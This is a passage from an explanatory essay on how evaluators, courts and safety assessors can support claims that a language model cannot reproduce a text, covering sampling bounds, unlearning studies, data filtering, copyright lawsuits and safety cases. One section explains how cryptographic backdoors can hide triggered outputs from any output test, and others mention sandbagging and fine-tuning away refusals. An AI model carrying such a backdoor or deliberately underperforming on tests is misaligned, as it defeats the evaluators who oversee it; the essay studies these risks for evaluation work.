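| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
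| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The attempts must also be independent, so 10,000 repeats of one prompt under greedy decoding count as a single attempt.

The bound applies only to the prompts the evaluator sampled. If all 10,000 attempts used one prompt, the result gives no bound for any other prompt. If the evaluator tried 100 prompts 100 times each, the bound for any one of them is 3%.

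If the evaluator drew the 10,000 prompts at random from real use, the bound applies to the average over all such prompts. Some prompts could still produce the text every time. If one request in 10,000 did so, the test would have a 37% chance of missing all of them. A test in English also gives no bound for requests in Russian. The model trained to forget *Harry Potter* gave correct answers in Russian.

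### Lessons from flight software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft computers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

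Their calculation has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing it to the same standard would take only 16 days. Language models are closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because an evaluator can run many attempts in parallel. Xun and colleagues have already generated a billion responses from a small model. If a billion attempts with one prompt all failed, the bound for that prompt would be 3 in a billion.

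The number of possible prompts is a much bigger obstacle. There are about 10⁶³ possible 14-token prompts for Llama 2, so an evaluator can test only a negligible share of them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no prior belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time t after surviving time t₀ is

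t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The system has only a 50% chance of running for as long as it already has without failing. If we count attempts instead of hours, the same formula gives a 50% chance that 10,000 failed attempts will be followed by another 10,000. After the first 10,000 failures, the chance that the next million attempts will all fail is 10,000 ÷ 1,010,000, or about 1%.

That forecast is pessimistic for a rare text. The calculation represents having no prior belief by treating all failure rates as equally likely, which makes very low rates implausible before the test begins. Somebody with good reason to think that the text was never in the training data could expect a much longer run of failed attempts, but that confidence would come almost entirely from the other evidence rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours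 wants to show that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and essentially has to believe this before the test starts.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and an output filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in a million requests. But if an unusual wording defeats both safeguards, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

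John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are difficult for every version. Testing the safeguards together is the only direct way to measure how often both fail, and it takes as many attempts as any other test for a rare event.

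Computing has become cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. This makes it more important to know whether the test software works and whether the procedure that judges each result is reliable. A language-model test can fail in the same ways. The program may format the prompts wrongly, or a filter may remove the text before the evaluator's program records it. Making more attempts with the same setup doesn't fix these faults. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit varies with the system and the evidence available about it.

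### Exact scores for a fixed list of prompts

For a known text and a model with open weights, teacher forcing gives much stronger evidence than sampling. Suppose an evaluator scores a passage after each of 10,000 prompts and finds that its highest probability is 10⁻¹⁵. If users made a million attempts a day for a century, they would make about 3.65 × 10¹⁰ attempts. The chance that at least one produced the exact passage is at most that number times 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 27,000, however the attempts were divided among the 10,000 prompts. A sampling test would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ failures to establish the same ceiling for a single prompt.

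When top-k sampling excludes one of the passage's tokens, the probability of generating the passage is exactly zero. Cooper and colleagues point out in their book study that the model then certainly cannot produce that wording from that prompt under that decoding rule.

A change to any of the three can undo that certainty. Correcting one word was enough with Llama 2 70B and the misprinted sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding gives every continuation except one a probability of zero, so a zero there is hardly informative. Scores under full sampling are more useful because they measure how unlikely the passage is with no cutoff.

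An exact score can support the claim that a model will not produce a text under stated conditions. It can't show that the text is missing from the weights, because a memorized passage can have a tiny probability under full sampling, as parts of *The Da Vinci Code* do.

### Planting texts to test the search

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects in a drug trial to ask how thorough the methods for detecting them were. An evaluator of a language model can measure this with positive controls:

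1. One team trains a copy of the model on a set of new texts. They should resemble the target text in length and style, and appear about as often as the target may have appeared in the real training data.
2. The team gives the evaluators a list containing these texts and similar ones that it did not use in training.
3. The evaluators run their usual search on the copy without knowing which texts are which.
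4. The first team reports the share of planted texts that the search found, which is the detection rate. It also reports how many of the other texts the search wrongly identified.

Researchers have already run a blind exercise of this kind for abilities, in the sandbagging experiment by the UK AI Security Institute.

Suppose the search finds 60% of the planted texts but not the real target. If the target is as easy to find as the planted texts, the search will miss it 40% of the time when it is present and every time when it is absent. The failure therefore multiplies the odds that the target is present by 0.4. The table shows how much a failed search changes an evaluator's belief for three detection rates.

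| Probability of presence before the search | After failure, 60% detection | After failure, 95% detection | After failure, 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% | 8% |

An evaluator who thought it 90% likely that the model had memorized a famous novel should still think it 78% likely after the failed search.

Repeating the search may not help, since it may miss the same texts again. Two different searches that each find 60% of the texts would together miss only 16% if their failures were independent, but the failures of the 27 programs were not. Instead of assuming independence, the evaluators can run both searches on the planted texts and count how many both miss.

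A lower detection rate also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. Suppose an evaluator searches for 1,000 passages chosen at random from a large collection and finds none. With perfect detection, the model holds at most about 0.3% of the collection, at 95% confidence. With a detection rate of 60%, the bound rises to about 0.3% ÷ 0.6, or 0.5%.

The detection rate is uncertain when there are few planted texts. Finding 12 of 20 gives an estimated rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Even finding all 20 shows only that the rate is at least 86%. Showing that it is at least 99% would require finding all of about 300 planted texts.

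Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran an experiment that works as an unblinded positive control. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on randomly generated names and birth years until the model answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. They then changed only the second half to hide some of the birth years. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, although the layers trained on them had not changed.

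Brief retraining on some of the hidden birth years brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31% after the same retraining. If we treat 31% as the score of a model that knows nothing, the method recovered about 78% of the hidden knowledge. A failure to recover facts with this method would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model has none hidden in this way, but weaker evidence that it has none hidden in some other way.

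### Texts that came back after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch. They are a useful test of claims that a text is absent from a model, because their developers often have evidence of success that later turns out to be incomplete.

Many evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled repeatedly from the *Harry Potter* model instead. Greedy decoding had suggested that the model no longer knew the answers to their questions, but sampling produced some of those answers. For 38% of the questions, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. Because this is an upper bound, it shows how little the greedy test had ruled out, but not how often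 the model would give the answers. Scholten and colleagues caution that their bounds apply only to the prompts they tested.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leakage grows with repeated attempts. For answers that are either right or wrong, their leak@k score is the average probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated the score from every possible group of k answers.

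One of their tests used TOFU, the same 4,000 questions about invented authors that Schwarzschild and colleagues used. The model first learned about all 200 authors, and an unlearning method was then applied to make it forget 20 of them. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the scores under full sampling as percentages and lists the unlearning methods by their published names.

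| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong for this test. A model that had never seen the 20 authors (second row) still scored 62.2% over 128 attempts, so most of the apparent leakage must come from lucky guesses or errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly accepted one answer in 200 would produce a score of 47% by itself. Only the excess over the second row is evidence of remaining knowledge. After 128 attempts, that excess is 21 points for GradDiff and 12 for NPO, while LoUK and BLUR-NPO score below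 the second row.

One example from a set of news articles also shows how guessing can look like leakage. The question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model trained without the article gave that answer in at least one of 64 attempts.

RULE, their own method, trains the model against the correct answers that it still produces when sampled. Its score of 4.1% is far below that of a model with no information about the authors. That is a good result if the aim is to keep the answers from appearing. But a model that gives the right answer less often than a model with no information about it may do so because its weights still hold information about that answer. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the fact been different.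 Suppose an unlearning method trains a model never to give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization began. If the true year had been 1949, the method would have trained the model to avoid 1949 instead, so the weights still depend on the answer.

Deeb and Roger use retraining to test whether facts have been removed from a model. They divide the supposedly forgotten facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others. They retrain the model on four groups, 628 facts in total, and test it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group returns, the model must still have held those facts, because the retraining data did not include them.

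On facts learned in its original training, the model's accuracy after unlearning and retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. The ratio includes lucky guesses, so the share of actual knowledge recovered is somewhat lower.

Deeb and Roger also tested a model whose developers had designed it to resist fine-tuning on harmful material. Some retraining settings failed to bring the information back. After trying many learning rates and lengths of training, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An evaluator who had stopped after a few settings could have wrongly concluded that the information had been removed.

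The results were different for birth years the model had learned in a short extra round of training. For two of the three unlearning methods, retraining brought accuracy back to less than 35% of the original model's. Unlearning may have removed these facts, because a short round of training may store them only superficially. Evaluators will usually plant texts for positive controls by fine-tuning too, so a search may find these texts more easily or less easily than texts the model saw during its main training.

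Deeb and Roger don't treat a failure to recover facts as proof that the facts were removed. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not recover the rest.

### Keeping the text out of the training data

A developer can also base an absence claim on how it made the model, but a good record with earlier models is only modest evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer with no prior belief should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%.

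A model can't memorize a text if neither the text nor any near-copy was in its training data, so keeping them out is a specific reason to expect that the model won't produce the text. A developer can search the whole training set for copies and near-copies of a known passage, but outsiders can do this only when the data is public. A careful search that finds none is stronger evidence against memorization than any number of failed prompts.

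Hazardous knowledge is harder to filter out because it can be worded in many ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about dual-use biology, which can be used for good or harm. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they used a program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, they rechecked some of the flagged documents with a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

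The filtered models had much less knowledge of the topic, with no observed loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about it. This test is demanding because the text could have taught the models the missing knowledge as well as revealed any hidden knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues report that others have consistently undone earlier attempts to make models resist tampering within several hundred steps or fewer.

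The model trained on all the data is a positive control. It answered about half of the multiple-choice questions on the topic correctly, which shows that the test can detect this knowledge in a model of the same design. Without such a control, a low score would be harder to interpret.

The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. So a model that lacks a text can still be part of a system that produces it.

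The questions also covered harmless knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge, so the results are indirect evidence about any particular set of hazardous instructions. A test of 6.9-billion-parameter models can't rule out that larger models might work out some of the missing information from general science.

Filters also miss documents. If 100,000 documents contained the same text and a filter caught 99% of them, 1,000 copies would remain, which might be enough for a model to memorize the text. A developer can estimate how many documents a filter misses by planting known documents in the data before filtering, just as an evaluator tests a search.

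### Backdoors that testing cannot find

All these methods assume that nobody built the model to defeat them. A dishonest developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and other researchers proved that the developer can make one that no feasible test of the outputs will find.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The developer keeps a secret key that produces valid signatures, and the model contains a procedure for checking them. The model gives whatever output the developer chose when an input carries a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is practically impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This construction is much like the model described earlier that outputs a text only when the prompt has a certain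 hash.

This result applies to testers who see only outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the checking procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that a tester cannot detect even with the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of model and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and did not prove this stronger result for large language models.

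The theorems concern deliberate sabotage. Ordinary training is not known to hide a memorized novel behind a signature check, so the theorems are a poor reason to doubt a careful search of an honestly trained model. They matter more when the model comes from a supplier the evaluator doesn't trust. In that case, searching the outputs can't rule out a planted text, however long the search runs, so the evaluator needs evidence about who trained the model and how.

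### Wording an absence claim

A defensible claim states what the evaluator tested, how sensitive the test was and what it left out. For a copyrighted passage and an open-weight model, with invented results, it might read:

> We tested version 2.1 of the model with its published weights, at temperature 1 and with no top-k or top-p cutoff. After each of the 10,000 prompts in our published list, the probability of the exact 50-token passage was below 10⁻¹⁵. We also sampled one answer to each of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's user requests. None contained the passage, even allowing for up to five token changes, so the average rate for such requests is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A separate search for prompts that produce the passage found none. In a blind test on a copy of the model, the same search found 12 of 20 similar passages that we had planted by fine-tuning.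 We did not test fine-tuned versions of the model, prompts in other languages, or systems that can retrieve documents. We do not claim that the passage is absent from the weights.

The evaluator could drop the last sentence only with evidence from the training data, such as a search of the whole set that found no copy or near-copy of the passage. If the evaluator had not run the test with planted passages, they should state in the claim that the prompt search's detection rate is unknown.

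## Who has to prove what in court and in safety assessments

A judge and a safety official could accept every number in an absence claim and still disagree about what to do, because they place the burden of proof on different parties and a mistake has different consequences for each. The judge might find that a publisher has failed to prove copying. The official might ask why the search missed eight of the 20 planted passages, and refuse to approve the model until somebody explains.

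### Two questions in a copyright case

A copyright owner can complain that the model itself contains a copy of a work, or that people who use the model receive copies. Proving one doesn't prove the other. A model can contain most of a novel that no user ever asks for, and a chatbot can give users an article it found on the web even though none of the article is in its weights.

The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice depends on this distinction. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, complained that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published on November 3, the court's adviser found nothing to support the assumption that Google had used the articles in training. The opinion, which does not bind the court, recommends setting aside the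 questions about training and ruling only on articles that the chatbot retrieves while answering.

American cases usually depend on market substitution, which is whether people could use the copy instead of buying or licensing the original. Cooper separates this question from memorization and extraction. Market substitution matters because of fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. The party that relies on the defense has to prove it, and harm to the market for the original is the most important factor.

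### Fifty tokens from Llama

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Meta admitted copying the books and argued that this was fair use, so what Llama could reproduce mattered mainly as evidence of harm to the market.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), experts for both sides tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Llama. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training data and never got more than 50 tokens from any book. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to reproducing text, but testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books and that the reproduced text was too short to matter.

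A 60% success rate on 50-token (37-word) passages would be very strong evidence of memorization, but it was weak evidence of market harm because passages that short don't substitute for a novel.

Meta won, but the ruling covers only these thirteen authors. The judge wrote that they "made the wrong arguments" and offered no evidence for a potentially winning one, that Llama would flood the market with competing books. That argument doesn't require Llama to have memorized anything.

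The 50-token finding also describes the tests in that case, not everything Llama can do. Cooper and colleagues' book study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen authors. The results may differ because they tested the base model, while Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from reproducing such text.

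### Song lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics to nine German songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and then asked for the chorus and the verses. In some chats, they used customized assistants they had set up as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full. None of the answers came from a web search.

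GEMA won its case against OpenAI in November 2025. Under the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the lyrics with the output is enough to prove memorization if the lyrics were in the training data, the prompt is simple and the match is long. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

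OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user could do that, it gave the model a riddle with 13 questions, such as what six times six is and which goalkeeper named Manuel won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. The answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's short questions were nothing like this riddle.

The riddle's questions determine every word of the answer, so it is a poor comparison for a song title, which doesn't determine the lyrics. As a negative control, anyone could write a similar riddle for a sentence that nobody has ever published, and the model would solve it just as well.

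The court held that memorized lyrics are a copy in the model even if extracting them is hard or requires full access to the weights. By that reasoning, a passage could count as a copy even if no realistic number of attempts would produce it. The court did not have to decide such a case, because ChatGPT had readily produced the lyrics.

The German court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, but accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes them. An elaborate prompt can therefore weaken a German claim, because the output may not prove memorization and the user may be held responsible for the copy.

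The judgment forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and from making them available in ChatGPT's answers. A filter could keep the lyrics out of the answers, but it would not change the weights. To show that it had complied with the ban on copies in the models, OpenAI might have to provide evidence that the weights don't contain the lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

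### Songs from Suno and pictures from Stability AI

The same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company that makes an AI music generator, on July 31, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, GEMA's prompts contained a song's title, its lyrics and a style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The output still contained recognizable musical elements of the originals. The lyrics in the output could not prove anything because they were in the prompt, but the melody must have come from another source.

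GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song. The court still considered the prompts simple, because repetition alone does not steer the output. This reasoning is sound for deciding whether the model contains the song, as long as 176 attempts could not produce such a close match by chance. Running the same number of attempts on songs written after the model's training would test this. Repetition matters much more for estimating what users receive. If only one of the 176 outputs had matched, the estimated rate would be about 0.6%, and an ordinary user might never receive the copy. The judgment is not final, and Morrison Foerster expects any appeal to focus partly on the finding about prompts.

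An English court reached a different result in November 2025, in a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK, because making the model there would have been unlawful. Getty did not argue that the finished model stored the training pictures. The High Court held that a model which does not store the pictures, and never has, cannot be an infringing copy. The London and Munich rulings therefore differ partly because the courts considered different facts. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

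Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced those outputs. Its trademark claim continued because some generated pictures contained Getty's watermarks. For this claim, Getty needed evidence that real users in the UK had received such pictures. The claim succeeded only in part, for some early versions of the model.

### Prompts that no ordinary user would write

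The dispute over contrived prompts is most developed in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" and had fed the articles to the chatbot, according to TechYes' *Openai new york times dismiss copyright claims lawsuit*. The company said that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products this way."

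OpenAI's argument is strongest on market harm. A person who pastes in half an article already has access to it, and the newspaper loses no readers over a copy that only the plaintiff's lawyers see. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2026) takes a similar view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that outputs under realistic conditions should determine how far OpenAI has transformed the original works.

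Copyright owners can reply that they have few other ways to find out what a model contains. They don't have the weights, and the company they are suing has the records of real use. A company can also remove the filter that makes a text hard to obtain, and users can share a prompt that works. Under the Munich court's approach, the copy in the model infringes even if nobody prompts the model to produce it.

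If a prompt is "contrived" because it contains the text, the output is not evidence of memorization. If it is contrived only in being unusual, a long match can still prove memorization, but it can't show how often users receive copies. The court therefore needs the full prompts to judge the newspaper's exhibit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for them in March 2026, along with permission to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit.

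### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

OpenAI's evidence about ordinary use comes from the 20 million chat logs that the court ordered it to hand over. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in them, a rate of 0.00012%. In the parallel case brought by authors, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of logs reproduce text from their books, usually a few dozen words at a time (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the motion).

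With 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million chats, so the sample is large enough to show that verbatim copying was rare in the logged chats. But at a rate of 1.2 per million, a chatbot that handled 100 million chats a day would produce about 120 copies a day. A rule that also counted near-verbatim matches might find more.

The publishers dispute the sample. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In July, the motion asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. When logs are missing, a statistician can only report that the estimate may be biased, but a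 court can make the party responsible bear the consequences.

A filter can also hide copying that a model would otherwise do. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. At the rate OpenAI gives for the 20 million chats, those logs would contain about 106 verbatim copies. A much higher number would suggest that the filter had hidden copying.

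OpenAI says in its brief that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates (summarized in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers answer that OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove the absence of market harm (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). As of November 11, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals but had not yet ruled on fair use (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

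### Disputed studies as evidence

Lawyers also rely on published research, and judges can rarely check it themselves. Cooper's critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* was partly a warning to people who wanted to cite the paper's coverage figures in lawsuits. Cooper takes no side on fair use, but argues that a finding about memorization does not automatically show market substitution.

Memorization researchers usually consider a false claim much worse than a missed case, so they insist on long matches and very low false-positive rates. A plaintiff, however, has an incentive to claim 85–90% of a book, because that sounds far more damaging than a list of long passages. But the defendant's expert can object that the larger figure lacks suitable negative controls, and a judge who rejects it may then distrust the genuine long passages too.

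Cooper says that a growing share of research on AI and copyright comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and considers disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest a bare minimum. A conflict of interest gives a court more reason to ask for the controls and the failed attempts, though it does not make a result wrong.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

In a safety assessment, the developer usually has to show that the system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and other researchers described how AI developers could do the same. Their simplest argument, called inability, is that the model could not cause the harm in question in any realistic setting.

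Arthur Goemans and other researchers published a template for such an argument later that year, using cyberattacks as the example. In outline, the developer does the following:

1. Name the harm and list the ways in which the model could contribute to it.
2. Work out which tasks the model would have to perform in each case.
3. Build tests of those tasks, preferably easier than the real thing, so that any model capable of the harm should pass them.
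4. Try as hard as a realistic attacker would to make the model pass.
5. If it still fails, argue that it could not perform the real tasks either.

The last step is an absence claim, with all the weaknesses of a failed search.

These weaknesses are a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. If a model counted as safe until somebody proved otherwise, a developer who searched less would find fewer problems and could release the model more easily. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to search, but before a release there may be no other side, and outsiders may not have the weights or the training data.

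The burden of proof can also be too heavy. Nobody can test every prompt, so a developer who had to prove that a model can never produce a given text could never release a capable model. Safety cases therefore usually compare what a person can do with the model to what they could already do without it, such as with a search engine or an older model.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The burden of proof is heaviest for developers who release open weights, because they can't take the weights back and anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. In August 2025, Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release.

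Researchers trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests and then to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a programming environment.

Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but the researchers judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

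The test was much more demanding than sending harmful requests to the finished model, because it covered modified versions and let the model search the web for information missing from its weights. But it shows only what one team could achieve with its 2025 methods and computing power, and anyone with the weights can keep trying with better methods.

The argument from o3 depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The comparison with other open models supports only the weaker claim that the release adds little to existing risk. Total risk could still grow a lot if every developer used that claim to justify a small step beyond the last release.

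This study measured abilities, not the probability of a particular text. A developer worried about one known document would also need to score it with teacher forcing before and after the fine-tuning.

### What developers and the EU require

Developers' own rules require more than ordinary prompting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get from the model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, required testers to assume that attackers might bypass safeguards or steal the weights, and so to test models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities.

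Anthropic also accepted the burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed stronger protections against helping with weapons, but it added them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for requiring them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses both settings. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should match the methods that realistic attackers would use, which may include fine-tuning, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Under its copyright chapter, developers should take appropriate and proportionate technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. The copyright chapter sets no maximum probability of generating such an output and no minimum length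 for a match.

The code's copyright commitment concerns outputs, so a developer could meet it with a good filter even if the text remained in the weights. Under the Munich court's rulings, the copy in the weights would still be unlawful. In the Suno case, the court pointed out that, under the code's own terms, following it is not the same as complying with copyright law.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

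A simple calculation shows why the same evidence can be enough in one setting and not in another. Let p be the probability that the model contains the text. If an evaluator treats the text as present, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p) × F, where F is what a false alarm costs. If the evaluator treats it as absent, the expected cost of a miss is p × M. Treating it as present is the cheaper choice when

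p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of a miss | Treat the text as present when p is above |
|---|---|
| One-ninth of a false alarm | 90% |
| The same as a false alarm | 50% |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% |
| 999 times a false alarm | 0.1% |

The second row resembles an ordinary American civil case, where a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. German judges have to be convinced of a fact, a stricter standard that is closer to the first row. The last two rows are more appropriate for a text that could help somebody kill many people.

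In the earlier example, an evaluator thinks a text is 10% likely to be in the model. If a search that finds 60% of planted texts fails to find this one, the probability falls to 4%. A copyright owner with no other evidence would lose. A safety evaluator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should still treat the text as present and keep the safeguards in place, because the probability is above 1%. To bring it below 1%, the failed search would need a detection rate of at least 91%.

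A low generation probability also has different implications in court and in a safety assessment. A rate of one in a million may be low enough to support a fair-use defense, because the harm to a newspaper grows with the number of readers who get copies. With instructions for a weapon, the first copy may do most of the harm. An attacker who has the weights could keep sampling until the model produced the instructions, and no provider could limit the number of attempts.

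Some hazardous texts don't justify such a strict standard. If the same instructions are easy to find in a library, a model that reproduces them adds little danger, and M is small. A false alarm also does harm, for example when a medical researcher can't get an answer. A developer who chooses a threshold should therefore state how much harm they expect from a miss and from a false alarm, so that others can dispute those estimates separately from the measurements.
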